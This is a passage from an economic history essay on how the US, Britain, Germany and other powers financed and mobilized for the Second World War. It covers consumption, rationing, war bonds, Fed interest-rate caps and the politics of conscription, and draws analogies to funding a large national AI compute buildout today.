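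Fishback, building on work by the economic historian Robert Higgs, argues that most Americans were worse off during the war. At official prices, consumption per head was the same in 1944 as in 1941. But those prices did not reflect the declining quality of goods, the effort of finding rationed ones, or the fact that some could not be bought at all. Factories stopped making cars and most other durable goods for civilians, and the government rationed meat, gasoline, shoes, sugar, coffee and many other goods. After correcting for hidden price increases, Fishback finds that consumption per head was lower throughout the war than in 1940, when the country was still recovering from the Depression.

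Small errors in measuring prices can produce this disagreement. Fishback puts wartime inflation at 5 percent a year by official prices and 9 percent by alternative estimates. Over two years, that difference turns flat consumption into a fall of about 7 percent. Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of starting year, since a worker who was unemployed in 1938 could be much better off in 1944 even if the average consumer was worse off than in 1941.

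Fishback has the stronger case on how much Americans sacrificed, because a price index cannot measure the loss to people who were not allowed to buy a car. Consumption figures also leave out the longer hours people worked. Even so, the American sacrifice was modest by the standards of the war. Richard Overy, in Broadberry and Harrison, reports that consumption per head fell by 25 percent in Germany between 1938 and 1942, and by 13 percent in Britain. German city dwellers lived mostly on potatoes and bread, and new clothes and shoes became rare.

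### Investment that could wait

A country can also free resources by letting houses, roads and civilian machinery wear out. Real private investment in the United States fell by almost two thirds between 1941 and 1943. House building for civilians stopped, and families kept driving their old cars. Non-military output could therefore fall while consumption held steady, at least by the official measure.

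War investment rose at the same time. Rockoff cites an estimate that the United States spent $29 billion on manufacturing buildings and equipment during the war. The same share of GDP today would be about $3 trillion. The spending included aluminum and magnesium plants and a new synthetic rubber industry. Germany and the Soviet Union had begun earlier. In 1939, about two thirds of German industrial investment and half of the Soviet capital investment budget went into war-related projects, according to Broadberry and Harrison's contributors.

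Industry in most of the warring countries did not deteriorate. Harrison finds that all six great powers in his study ended the war with more machine tools than they had at its start. Lasting losses were more likely in housing, household goods, vehicles and ships.

AI investment would compete with other investment even more directly, because data centers and power plants need builders and electrical equipment that housing and factories also use. Putting off other projects could release several percent of GDP quite quickly, but not indefinitely, because buildings and machines eventually need replacing.

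Governments in a hurry also invested badly. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, compares two complaints from the world wars. In 1917, the German interior minister said that finished and half-finished factories stood useless across the country because they lacked coal and workers. In 1942, American army officers warned of tanks without guns and plants without equipment. Harrison thinks the two countries made much the same mistake. It did little harm to the United States, which was rich enough to absorb the waste, but it helped push Germany into economic decline.

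### Goods from abroad

Britain and Germany both relied heavily on foreign resources but obtained them in opposite ways. Britain bought goods overseas, received American aid, and paid many other suppliers in sterling they could not spend until after the war. Edgerton calculates that the real value of British imports was higher in 1943 and 1944 than before the war. Because Britain imported food, people who would otherwise have had to farm could serve in the armed forces or work in arms factories.

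Germany took part of what it needed for the war from the countries it occupied. In Broadberry and Harrison, Hein Klemann estimates that occupied Europe contributed 118 billion Reichsmarks, or 28.6 percent of the cost of Germany's war. His estimate includes forced labor and goods seized without payment. Other estimates range from Adam Tooze's 25 percent to Götz Aly's 70 percent. Klemann's figure fits the trade data better than Aly's. In 1943, Germany's net imports equaled about a fifth of its military spending, not counting the output of forced workers inside Germany.

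Conquest yielded the most resources in rich countries. Harrison reports that Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and a similar share from the industrial Czech lands. It got far less from the agrarian east, which Hitler had intended to supply Germany's food and raw materials. France alone supplied as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union. According to Klemann, western Europe contributed 1,170 Reichsmarks per head and eastern Europe 90.

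How much Germany got from an occupied country depended on its method as well as the country's wealth. In the west, Germany mostly placed orders with local firms and made the occupied governments or their central banks pay. Production boomed until the autumn of 1941, when coal and raw materials ran short. Later the Germans rounded up workers and sent them to Germany. Klemann estimates that for every person they took, two more went into hiding, so the occupied economies lost more than Germany gained.

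French GDP had fallen by about 45 percent by 1943. Taking 30 to 40 percent of what remained would have given Germany the equivalent of 8 to 10 percent of its own GDP. This was a large contribution, but most of Germany's 70 percent military burden still had to come from Germans and forced workers in Germany.

A government in an AI race would more likely import chips and borrow abroad than seize foreign factories. Its position would be closer to Britain's, and it would depend on suppliers willing to sell.

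### Why rich countries with secure trade held out

Japan and the Soviet Union both reached very high military burdens despite low incomes, but only the Soviet economy survived the strain. In 1938, GDP per head was $2,356 in Japan and $2,150 in the Soviet Union, compared with $5,126 in Germany, $5,983 in Britain and $6,134 in the United States.

A poor country has less output left once its people have eaten. Harrison argues that the bigger problem was getting food from farms to cities, and he describes how this went wrong in the First World War:

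1. The army took young men and horses from the farms.
2. Factories switched to weapons and stopped making the cloth and metal goods that peasants wanted to buy.
3. With little to buy, peasants ate their crops or fed them to their animals instead of selling them.
4. Food prices in the cities soared.
5. Governments held down the prices they paid to farmers, which made farmers even less willing to sell.

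City workers then went hungry even if the country had enough food in total. Russia broke down first, followed by Austria-Hungary and then Germany. Britain and the United States paid their farmers more, and the farmers grew more.

Harrison supports this account with statistics from both wars. Across 14 cases, prewar income, distance from the fighting and a dummy variable for the Soviet command economy explain about four fifths of the variation in how fast governments shifted output to the war. In his equation, doubling income per head is associated with a shift about 19 percentage points larger in the first full year of fighting. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how he sets up the test. In a separate test of how much total output grew, income has no significant effect until he removes the variables for distance. The countries farthest from the fighting were also the richest,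 so it is hard to separate the effects of income and distance.

Income alone did not determine how far a country mobilized in the Second World War. Italy was about 50 percent richer per head than the Soviet Union, yet it mobilized far less. Harrison attributes Japan's failure mainly to the same loss of imports that held Italy back. Both countries had small economies that relied on foreign fuel and materials. Japan had conquered territory rich in raw materials, but by 1944 it could not ship enough bauxite home to make the aluminum its aircraft factories needed.

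Britain depended on imports even more than Italy or Japan did. It could mobilize without major breakdowns in food or power because Allied navies kept the sea routes open and because it had the transport and administration to ration what arrived.

The Soviet Union was the exception among poor countries in its ability to mobilize for war. It was large and nearly self-sufficient, and it received Allied aid. The state also controlled the harvest, because it had forced peasants onto collective farms before the war. Russian peasants had fed themselves first in the First World War, but in the Second, as Harrison puts it, the army and war workers ate first and the peasants got whatever was left. Collective farming was inefficient, and it had contributed to a terrible famine long before the war began.

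### Whether a richer country has more to spare

By 1987, the last year in Harrison's table, American GDP per head had reached $20,880 in 1990 dollars, 3.4 times its 1938 level, and it has grown since. If the government had taken 40 percent of that for one purpose, $12,500 per head would have remained, about twice total output per head in 1938. The government could have taken 68 percent and still left people with as much non-military output per head as in 1944.

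By this reasoning, the economic ceiling for a rich country today is well above 40 percent of GDP. Broadberry and Harrison write that the world wars reached the limit of what a modern economy could sustain "at the time," so the limit could be higher now. Rich countries also employ very few people in farming, so they are unlikely to break down as Russia did in 1917.

Any estimate of how much higher the limit is would be a guess. Harrison warns against applying his findings outside the period from 1914 to 1945, and his equation shows why. For American income in 1987, it predicts a shift of 47 percentage points in the first full year of a war, more than the entire American increase in the Second World War.

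The comparison with 1944 also assumes that people could go back to living as they did then. That might be physically possible, but people now have mortgages, long commutes and expensive medical care that depend on much higher incomes. In the full-employment example, a 34 percent cut would undo about twenty years of growth. Growth since 1945 has greatly raised the economic limit on spending, but it may not have raised the political limit, which depends on how large a fall in living standards people will accept. Because the economy now has little slack, spending a given share of GDP also requires a larger fall than it did during the war.

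Trade could matter more than income. While trade is secure, the AI buildout's heavy reliance on imports is an advantage for the United States, as imports were for Britain, because foreign workers make much of what the country needs. If a blockade or a war cut off the supply of chips, the United States could free a third of its output from civilian use and still be unable to turn much of it into computing power.

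## How governments paid for the war

A government has to pay for the labor and materials it moves into war production. The Congressional Research Service report *Financing Issues and Economic Effects of American Wars* lists four ways to do this: raise taxes, cut other spending, borrow from the public, or create money. Higher taxes and spending cuts take purchasing power from someone else, so total demand stays about the same. Borrowing and money creation add to demand, which mostly pushes up prices in a fully employed economy.

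The United States had little civilian spending to cut. By Tassava's figures, non-defense federal spending fell from 7.7 percent of GDP in 1940 to 5.5 percent in 1944, as the government ended New Deal programs such as the Works Progress Administration. Nearly all the money for the war had to come from taxes, borrowing and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

### Taxes on wages and profits

About 4 million Americans had to pay federal income tax in 1939, and 43 million did in 1945. The lowest rate, 23 percent, applied to people earning as little as $500 a year, and the highest was 94 percent.

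Most of the new taxpayers had never set money aside for an annual tax bill. From 1943, employers withheld the tax from each paycheck and passed it to the Treasury. The government got its money sooner, and workers had less to spend on scarce goods.

Congress also taxed excess profits, meaning profits above what a company had earned before the war or above a set return on its capital. The rate eventually reached 95 percent, and Britain's reached 100 percent in 1940. Rates this high made it harder for companies to get rich from the war, but they also weakened the incentive to control costs, because the government bore nearly all of any extra expense.

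Federal revenue rose from about 8 percent of GDP in 1941 to more than 20 percent in 1945, but spending rose much faster. Price Fishback, in Broadberry and Harrison, puts the deficit at 27.5 percent of GDP in 1943.

### War bonds and cheap credit

The Treasury hired celebrities to advertise war bonds and let workers buy them through automatic payroll deductions. Tassava reports that 85 million Americans bought more than $185 billion of these securities. But the economic historian Harold Vatter, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Fiscal and monetary policy during World War II* (2009), estimates that individuals' holdings of government securities grew by only $49 billion. Hall and Sargent (2022) find in *Three world wars* that all private American investors together added $193 billion between September 1939 and December 1945. On these figures, banks, insurers and other institutions provided about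 three quarters of the private money.

A government that borrows this much would normally have to offer higher interest rates. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Inflation* (Kliesen and Wheelock, 2023) describes how the Federal Reserve prevented that. From 1942, it kept the yield on three-month Treasury bills at 3/8 percent and capped long-term bond yields at 2.5 percent. The Fed bought whatever private investors turned down at those yields, paying with newly created money.

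The cap also made bonds safer to own. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so the Fed's promise to hold rates down meant investors could expect to sell without much loss. Long-term bonds paid more than bills and now carried little extra risk, so investors bought the bonds and left the bills to the Fed, which held three quarters of them by the end of 1945. The Fed still bought only 7 percent of all new debt, by Hall and Sargent's count. Kliesen and Wheelock think its promise probably encouraged the public to hold much of the rest.

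### How much came from taxes and how much from borrowing

Hall and Sargent start from the government's budget, in which

spending + interest = taxes + new borrowing + new money

They measure how far each item departed from its peacetime level between December 1941 and August 1945. They then adjust for growth and inflation, which shrink old debt relative to GDP and so make room for new debt. The war cost 118 percent of one year's GDP, which the government covered as follows:

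| | Percent of one year's GDP | Share of the cost (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes | 35.8 | 30 |
| Interest-bearing debt | 54.5 | 46 |
| Money creation | 12.0 | 10 |
| Real GDP growth | 9.0 | 8 |
| Inflation | 6.1 | 5 |
| Other | 1.1 | 1 |

Hall and Sargent's estimate that taxes paid for 30 percent of the war is better than Tassava's 45 percent, or $136.8 billion out of $304 billion. The $136.8 billion is close to everything the federal government collected from fiscal 1941 to fiscal 1945, including money it would have raised and spent in peacetime.

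Debt and money creation together came to 66.5 percent of a year's GDP. This fits Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, which puts wartime borrowing at over 60 percent of GDP for the United States and over 100 percent for Britain and Japan. Like his figure for British railways, these are totals over several years. Spread over the 3.7 years that the United States was fighting, 66.5 percent is about 18 percent of GDP a year. Britain fought for six years, so 100 percent is about 17 percent a year.

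Aschenbrenner converts total American wartime borrowing to more than $17 trillion in today's economy. That is 17 times the $1 trillion a year he projects for AI, but annual wartime borrowing was only about six times as large, at 18 percent of GDP compared with 3 percent for AI.

### How rationing turned wages into loans

War work raised incomes while the supply of consumer goods stood still or shrank. Suppose workers earn $100 and pay $15 in tax, but the shops have only $60 worth of goods at current prices. Without controls, workers would spend the remaining $85 and bid prices up by about 42 percent. They would end up with the same goods and no savings, and the government would have to pay more for its own supplies.

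If the government fixes prices and rations the goods, workers can spend only $60 and have to save the other $25. Some buy war bonds. Others leave the money in the bank, and the bank buys government debt with it. Either way, the state can borrow the wages that people could not spend.

The Office of Price Administration, which Congress created in January 1942, ran this system in the United States. It tried to hold most prices at their March 1942 levels, while another agency limited wage increases to about 15 percent. Vatter estimates that wartime incomes exceeded the available consumer goods by $290 billion before tax. Personal taxes absorbed 23 percent of the excess and higher prices absorbed 29 percent. Households saved 41 percent of the excess, putting 17 percent into government securities and keeping 24 percent as cash and bank deposits.

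Britain relied on the same methods but taxed more heavily. The standard rate of income tax reached 50 percent in 1941. In 1940, John Maynard Keynes had proposed that the government take part of people's wages as compulsory savings and repay the money after the war. The Treasury adopted a small version of his plan. Exchange controls stopped savers from moving their money abroad.

Germany hid more of its borrowing. The Nazi government had frozen prices in 1936, and during the war it did not ask the public to buy war bonds. People deposited what they could not spend, and savings banks and insurers put the money into government debt, so many Germans lent to the state without having chosen to.

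### What happened when controls ended

Prices rose by 3.5 percent a year under the strictest American controls, from April 1942 to June 1946, and at an annual rate of 28 percent in the six months after controls ended. Some of the later rise was inflation that official prices had hidden during the war. Households also had years of savings to spend and few goods to spend them on. Inflation averaged 14.5 percent a year from July 1946 to December 1947, according to Kliesen and Wheelock, before prices began to fall slightly in 1949.

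Inflation made bondholders pay for part of the war after it was over. Hall and Sargent calculate that an investor who held a representative mix of Treasury securities from 1939 and reinvested all the interest had lost 30 percent in purchasing power by 1951. That year, President Truman said that "we paid in inflation for our failure to tax enough." German savers lost far more, as the currency reform of 1948 wiped out over 90 percent of the value of their bank savings.

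American federal debt held by the public rose from 42 percent of GDP in 1941 to a record 106 percent in 1946. Hall and Sargent, who leave out debt held by the Federal Reserve and value the rest at market prices, find that the ratio fell from 90 percent in 1945 to 36 percent in 1960. Inflation lowered it by 39 percentage points, economic growth by 16, and budget surpluses before interest by 13, while payments to bondholders raised it by 14.

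The debt was therefore manageable partly because the spending stopped. Kliesen and Wheelock trace the modern case for wartime borrowing to the economist Robert Barro, who argued that governments should borrow for temporary needs to avoid sharp increases in tax rates. This argument is weaker for an AI race that might last ten years or more.

### The starting point today

The United States would enter an AI race with much more debt, higher taxes and higher interest rates than it had when it entered the war. Most of the current figures come from *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026), and the interest costs come from *The budget deficit swells, while the cost of debt rises* (Peck, 2026).

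| | 1941–42 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt held by the public (percent of GDP) | 42 | 100 |
| Federal revenue (percent of GDP) | 8 | 17 |
| Net interest costs (percent of GDP) | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Long-term interest rate (percent) | 2.5 or less | above 5 |

The federal government spent $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026 and collected $5.4 trillion, leaving a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP while the economy was near full employment. Net interest is the highest on record as a share of GDP and exceeds defense spending. Social Security, the public pension system, cost $1.67 trillion, and Medicare, which pays for older people's health care, cost $1.07 trillion. Together they equal nearly 9 percent of GDP.

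These pressures will grow even without an AI race. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) summarizes Congressional Budget Office projections that deficits will average 6.1 percent of GDP over the next decade, and that debt will pass its postwar record by 2030 and reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036. The projections assumed a ten-year interest rate of about 4 percent, one percentage point below the actual rate in October. If rates stay that much higher, Ma reports, interest could reach 5.9 percent of GDP within a decade. The reserve funds behind Social Security pensions and Medicare's hospital coverage will run out in 2032 and 2033, according to Axios' *America's capital crunch*.

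### Whether wartime methods would still work

All this suggests that Washington has little room to borrow. About a third of the debt held by the public matures within a year, so higher interest rates would quickly raise the government's interest costs. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, each extra percentage point on the average rate eventually costs 1 percent of GDP a year. AI companies are borrowing from the same investors. The Next Web's *The US government and the AI industry are both betting on debt* also cites an International Monetary Fund warning that investors no longer accept lower returns for the safety of US government bonds.

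But a government that feared for the country's survival would not have to borrow on these terms. It could raise taxes, stop savers from moving money abroad and have the central bank cap interest rates, as wartime governments did. A debt of 100 percent of GDP is not a fixed limit either. Britain ended the war owing more than twice its GDP, and Japan has owed that much for years without a debt crisis.

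This reply is strongest on taxes. Congress cannot repeat the wartime gain from bringing tens of millions of people into the income tax. Income and payroll taxes already supplied 86 percent of federal revenue in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). Congress could still raise tax rates, though. Federal, state and local taxes together take about a quarter of American GDP, while France and Denmark collect more than 40 percent in peacetime.

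Capping interest rates would be harder than it was in 1942, when the Fed bought bonds with bank reserves that paid no interest. Since 2008 it has paid interest on reserves, so when it buys a bond it replaces one interest-bearing government debt with another. For the government to borrow as cheaply as it did during the war, the Fed would have to cut the rate it pays banks, or Congress would have to make banks hold reserves that pay little or nothing.

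A cap also depends on what investors expect. In 1947 the Fed held long-term rates down with little effort, even though inflation was close to 20 percent, because people expected prices to fall again as they had after the First World War. After the Korean War began in 1950, people expected inflation to last. To defend the cap, the Fed had to increase its bond holdings by about a third in under a year, and it gave up the commitment in March 1951. Investors who remember the inflation of 2021–22 might behave more like those of 1950.

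Savers also have more alternatives now. Hall and Sargent point out that wartime Americans had few goods to buy, could not invest abroad and faced social pressure to buy bonds. Washington could keep American savings in the country, but it could not force foreigners to keep lending, and they held 26 percent of Treasury debt at the end of 2021, compared with less than 1 percent at the end of 1945.

Today's debt means that a government would need wartime controls at a lower level of spending than it did in 1941, though it does not set a hard limit on spending.

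### Illustrative plans for 10 and 40 percent of GDP

The plans below show how the federal government could use roughly the wartime mix of taxes and borrowing to spend an extra 10 percent of GDP on AI, about $3.2 trillion a year, or an extra 40 percent, about $13 trillion. They assume that GDP in dollars grows by 5 percent a year and that the government pays an average of 5 percent interest on its debt. Because the two rates are equal, growth offsets interest, and the ratio of debt to GDP rises each year by the deficit before interest, measured as a share of GDP.

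| Percent of GDP | Now | 10 percent plan | 40 percent plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes | – | 4 | 15 |
| Cuts in other federal spending | – | 1 | 3 |
| Extra borrowing | – | 5 | 22 |
| Federal revenue | 17 | 21 | 32 |
| Deficit before interest | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Debt after four years | 100 | 132 | 200 |
| Interest after four years | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |

The 10 percent plan would be painful but would not require a war economy. Federal revenue would be slightly above its wartime peak. Including today's interest bill, the deficit would start at about 11 percent of GDP, a little below the 12.3 percent of 2021. Part of the borrowing would replace money that AI companies now raise themselves. But the debt would reach 180 percent of GDP after ten years, which would be hard to sustain, so a government that expected a long race would do better to pay for nearly all of the program with taxes.

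In the 40 percent plan, the taxes are easier to imagine than the borrowing. Total taxes, including state and local, would be about 40 percent of GDP, close to the French and Danish levels. The spending cuts would equal about a third of the cost of Social Security and Medicare. But the first-year deficit would be about 28 percent of GDP, as large as in 1943, and someone would have to save that much income to lend it. American households ordinarily save only a few percent of GDP.

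Faster growth would lower debt relative to GDP under both plans. If AI raised growth in dollar GDP to 10 percent a year while interest rates stayed at 5 percent, debt after four years would be 113 percent of GDP in the smaller plan and 176 percent in the larger one. A government could not count on this, because investors would probably demand higher interest rates in a fast-growing economy.

If the Fed instead held the average interest rate at 2.5 percent, with growth at 5 percent, the larger plan would leave debt at 187 percent of GDP and interest payments at 4.7 percent of GDP. That would cut the interest bill by more than half, but it would not produce the savings the government needed to borrow. To get those savings, the government would probably have to ration consumer goods and control prices and capital for as long as the spending lasted.

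## The political conditions that made wartime mobilization possible

Rationing, forced saving and steep taxes worked only because people put up with them. Seven conditions might explain why they did:

- a visible attack on the country
- a named enemy
- a belief that defeat would mean destruction
- a sense that everyone was sharing the sacrifice
- an expected end
- a state able to run economic controls
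- coercion

The six great powers in Harrison's table provide a rough test of these conditions. A condition was not necessary if a country spent about 40 percent of its output on the war without it, and it was not enough on its own if a country met it and still spent little. Six cases can rule out some simple theories, but they are too few to prove one.

### Spending in peace and in war

The table shows military spending as a percentage of national output.

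| | Last full year of peace | First full year of war | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 (1940) | 31 (1942) | 42 (1943–44) |
| United Kingdom | 7 (1938) | 44 (1940) | 55 (1943) |
| Soviet Union | 17 (1940) | 61 (1942) | 61 (1942–43) |
| Germany | 17 (1938) | 40 (1940) | 70 (1943) |
| Japan | – | 33 (1942) | 76 (1944) |
| Italy | 8 (1939) | 23 (1941) | 23 (1941) |

The 1938 figures come from Harrison's earlier paper and are shares of net product, so they are slightly high by comparison. Japan has no peacetime figure because it had been fighting China since 1937, and 1942 was its first full year at war with the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union was at war with Finland in early 1940.

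None of these countries spent more than about a fifth of its output on the military in peacetime, and shares rose above 30 percent only during war. The two that came close to a fifth in peacetime were dictatorships. Soviet leaders had treated foreign attack as a permanent danger throughout the 1920s and 1930s.

A country could mobilize heavily without first being attacked on its own territory. Germany started the war, and its military burden passed 50 percent in 1941, when it had suffered only limited bombing. The British and American cases suggest, however, that a visible attack can speed up mobilization.

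### Why Britain rearmed so late

From 1919, British military planners assumed that no major war would come within ten years. The government began to rearm in 1935, after it had dropped that assumption and identified Germany and Japan as potential aggressors. In 1938, the military still received only 7 percent of national income. Harrison explains that officials feared financial instability more than attack, even though many workers were unemployed.

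The government lifted its restrictions one at a time. Until March 1938, it did not allow rearmament to interfere with normal trade. It kept the doctrine of a "war of limited liability," which ruled out any major re-equipment of the army, until German troops occupied Prague in March 1939.

The occupation of Prague changed what the British believed about Hitler, even though it was not an attack on Britain. He had broken the agreement he signed at Munich less than six months earlier, so negotiation no longer looked like a substitute for weapons. The military burden roughly doubled in 1939, to 15 percent. It reached 44 percent in 1940, when Germany defeated France and threatened to invade Britain.

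Winston Churchill replaced Neville Chamberlain as prime minister in May 1940 and put the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook in charge of aircraft production. Beaverbrook got much of the credit for the surge in fighter output that summer. Harrison cites later research that gives more weight to the factories and aircraft designs Beaverbrook inherited and to the shock of the French defeat. Britain could act on its fear quickly in 1940 partly because it had started preparing in 1935.

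### The United States before Pearl Harbor

The American buildup also began before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. The military burden rose from 2 percent in 1940 to 11 percent in 1941, and nearly all of the 1941 spending took place in peacetime.

Congress had approved far more than the military could spend at once. Higgs notes in an essay for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, that Congress appropriated $36 billion for the War Department alone between mid-1940 and late 1941, more than the army and navy together had spent in the First World War. That equaled more than a third of GDP in 1940, or about a fifth of GDP in 1942, so military spending was on course to rise well above 11 percent of GDP even without an attack. The main political change had come in the summer of 1940, after the fall of France.

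Polls show Americans had little interest in foreign threats until Germany began to win. A 1935 survey by *Fortune* magazine found that 17 percent felt least friendly toward Germany, while 51 percent made no distinction among foreign powers. Two years later, 31 percent named Germany as the country they liked least, according to Time's *WAR & PEACE*. After the war began in September 1939, Gallup found 90 percent opposed to declaring war on Germany and 8 percent in favor.

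*Poll* (1941), a newspaper report on Gallup's surveys, shows that the share of Americans who wanted to help Britain even at the risk of war then rose quickly, from 36 percent in May 1940 to 52 percent in September and 68 percent in January 1941. But only 12 percent would have voted to enter the war in January 1941, according to the Gallup archive at ibiblio. In April, 17 percent were willing to send part of the army to Europe (Teaching American History, selection of polls).

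Rauchway, in *Historians and the isolationists*, finds that when polls asked whether to enter the war or stay out, the answers shifted only slightly during 1941. But that question presented the war as a free choice. In April, 68 percent of respondents favored going to war if there was no other way to defeat Germany and Italy. By September, 70 percent thought defeating Germany was more important than staying out, and 62 percent wanted the navy to shoot at German warships on sight (Gallup, 1941).

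Congress, too, was more willing to provide money than men. The Pittsburgh Press' *Record on defense bills* (1941) lists the four defense proposals by President Roosevelt that had met strong opposition since 1939: the sale of arms to countries at war, the draft, Lend-Lease aid to allies, and longer service for draftees. None was a military budget. Lend-Lease passed the Senate in March 1941 by 60 votes to 31.

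The draft caused the most bitter fight. A Republican congressman introduced the bill on June 20, 1940, two days before France surrendered, according to American Heritage. Congress took 86 days to approve it. During that time, protesters hanged a senator in effigy on the Capitol lawn and two congressmen had a fistfight on the House floor, The Pittsburgh Press (1940) reported. The final House vote was 233 to 124, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 76th Congress*.

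Because so many people opposed the draft, Congress limited draftees' service to 12 months. In July 1941 Roosevelt asked Congress to extend it. In August the Senate approved 18 more months by 45 votes to 30. The House approved the extension by 203 to 202, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, the Senate voted 79 to 2 to make more men liable for service, according to Voteview. Congress then kept draftees in uniform for the duration of the war.

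Pearl Harbor changed Americans' willingness to fight more than their willingness to pay for the war. It also ended the argument over whether to stop civilian production, which the government had hesitated to do in peacetime.

### Fear, distance and planning

Historians once explained differences in mobilization by how close each country was to the fighting. The Soviet Union was closest and mobilized most, Britain came next, and the United States was farthest away and mobilized least. Others credited central planning, and ranking the three countries by how centrally planned they were gives the same order.

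Harrison rejects both explanations in his 1998 study because they fail for the Axis powers. Italy's military burden was slightly lower in 1943, when Allied troops landed there, than in 1941. Japan placed its economy under highly centralized control but mobilized slowly, and it collapsed soon after it had mobilized. Soviet mobilization peaked while the country's administration was in chaos, and Germany mobilized heavily despite constant rivalry among its agencies.

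Distance from the front does matter in his later statistics on both world wars, so being close may raise spending somewhat on average. But Italy shows that it does not guarantee high spending.

The belief that defeat would mean destruction also explains only some of the wartime mobilizations. Soviet citizens had good reason to hold it, and many acted on it without waiting for orders. Factories were already converting to war production in the first days of the German invasion, when Moscow gave little direction, and local managers and workers carried out much of the evacuation of industry on their own initiative. But the United States reached 42 percent although Americans were in no comparable danger, and Germany reached 52 percent while it was still winning.

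A country could thus spend 40 percent of GDP on the military without fearing destruction. That fear probably had more effect on how much hardship people would accept, and people in the Soviet Union would accept far more than people in the United States.

Harrison argues that mobilization required a country to keep its economy integrated under intense stress. Farms had to keep feeding cities, mines had to keep supplying factories, and imports had to keep arriving. Italy and Japan could not manage this without their imports, and the Axis powers were poor at sharing resources. He attributes the Soviet Union's ability to hold its economy together to coercion, leadership, national feeling, planning and rationing, and a system that prevented farmers from withholding food.

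This explanation could become circular, because the best evidence that an economy can hold together is that it did. Harrison partly avoids the problem by pointing to weaknesses that existed before the war, such as Italy's and Japan's reliance on imported fuel. His list for the Soviet Union is less helpful, because the five things on it happened at once and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

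It also explains only what a government could achieve once it was determined to mobilize. Britain in 1938 and the United States in 1940 spent little on their militaries, though their economies could have sustained more. Their limit was political, while Italy's in 1943 was mainly economic.

### How much governments had to force people

All six powers conscripted soldiers but differed in how far they forced civilians to work. Britain, a democracy, directed workers to the jobs where it needed them. In Nazi Germany, the Reich Labour Office resisted compulsory service for German workers until after the Allied landings in France in June 1944, preferring to bring in forced laborers from occupied countries. The United States was the only major Ally that never directed industrial labor.

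American workers moved into war industries largely because those industries were hiring. Unions also gained from the war. Tassava describes a rule that let unions count new employees as members and collect dues from their paychecks if the employer already recognized the union. Union membership grew from 10.5 million in 1941 to 14.75 million in 1945.

Reaching 40 percent therefore did not require forcing civilians into particular jobs. But the American government still drafted millions of men, rationed consumer goods and stopped companies from making cars for civilians. It could let workers choose their jobs because these controls left them with so few alternatives.

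### Conscription and the demand to tax the rich

Conscription gave supporters of higher taxes on the rich a strong argument: if the state could take a poor family's sons, it could also take a rich family's money. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2010) argues that mass warfare led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy to make the burden fairer.

The wartime argument was that the rich owed compensation because government policy had favored them. Many escaped the draft, and some profited from the war. The more familiar argument is that a rich person can spare a dollar more easily than a poor one. *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book in the New Rambler Review, calls this the "ability to pay" doctrine.

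Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, test the theory on two centuries of inheritance taxes. They compare the change in tax rates in countries that mobilized for mass warfare with the change over the same years in countries that did not, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between the countries. They find very strong evidence that mass mobilization raised inheritance taxes, and little evidence that giving more people the vote did.

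Juliana Londoño Vélez reaches a similar conclusion about top income tax rates. Her study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), covers wars in which more than 2 percent of a country's population served.

The main objection is that wars also leave governments deep in debt. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) uses a model of two competing parties to show that debt alone could lead to higher taxes on the rich. Each party has to propose taxes that cover the debt, and each tax loses votes. Both parties therefore tax whichever group provides the most revenue for each vote lost. If incomes are very unequal, that group is the rich, so larger debts make taxes more progressive even if nobody cares about fairness. Conscription and debt rose together in the world wars, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing countries.

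Tchaouchev avoids this problem by comparing places within Britain after the First World War. The national debt was the same everywhere, but some areas had lost many more of their conscripts than others. He used the home addresses of 839,626 dead soldiers and the 1911 census to estimate death rates for 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point in the death rate, Labour and other left-wing parties gained 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections from 1918 to 1935.

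Members of Parliament from places with high death rates were also more likely to support progressive taxes. The effect was strongest among Conservatives, whose party traditionally opposed direct taxation. These results are good evidence that people cared about fairness, though the effect on elections was modest. Raising the death rate by 3 percentage points everywhere would have given the left 91 more seats over seven general elections, or about 13 per election.

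Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too. He cites research on Germany, where places with more war deaths gave more votes to the extreme right, so heavy losses do not always produce demands for the same policies. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) argue that the rich push for lower taxes during a war because they expect it to destroy some of their wealth. They conclude that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to stop it.

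The fairness argument explains who paid for the war better than it explains how much governments spent. All six powers conscripted mass armies, so comparing them cannot show whether any could have reached the same military burden without conscription. Conscription did make steep taxes easier to defend, but supporters of progressive taxes lost ground as memories of the wars faded, according to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, another review of the book.

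### The terms offered to American business

In October 1940, a *Fortune* survey found that 77 percent of business executives had reservations about rearmament work because they thought the Roosevelt administration was hostile to business. Many companies also feared losing customers to rivals that kept making civilian goods. That year, Walter Reuther, a leader of the auto workers' union, proposed switching car factories to making aircraft. The car companies rejected his plan and did not fully convert to war production until 1942.

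The army's usual way of buying discouraged companies further. The army advertised for a fixed quantity of a specific item, collected sealed bids and chose the lowest. A company that had never built a bomber had little idea what one would cost, so a fixed-price contract could ruin it.

Congress began to relax these rules in 1938, when it allowed small "educational orders" through which companies learned to make complex weapons. From June 1940, the government could also pay up to 30 percent of a contract in advance so that companies could buy land and equipment. *Acquisition in World War II*, by Bokel and Clark, describes how negotiated contracts gradually replaced sealed bids.

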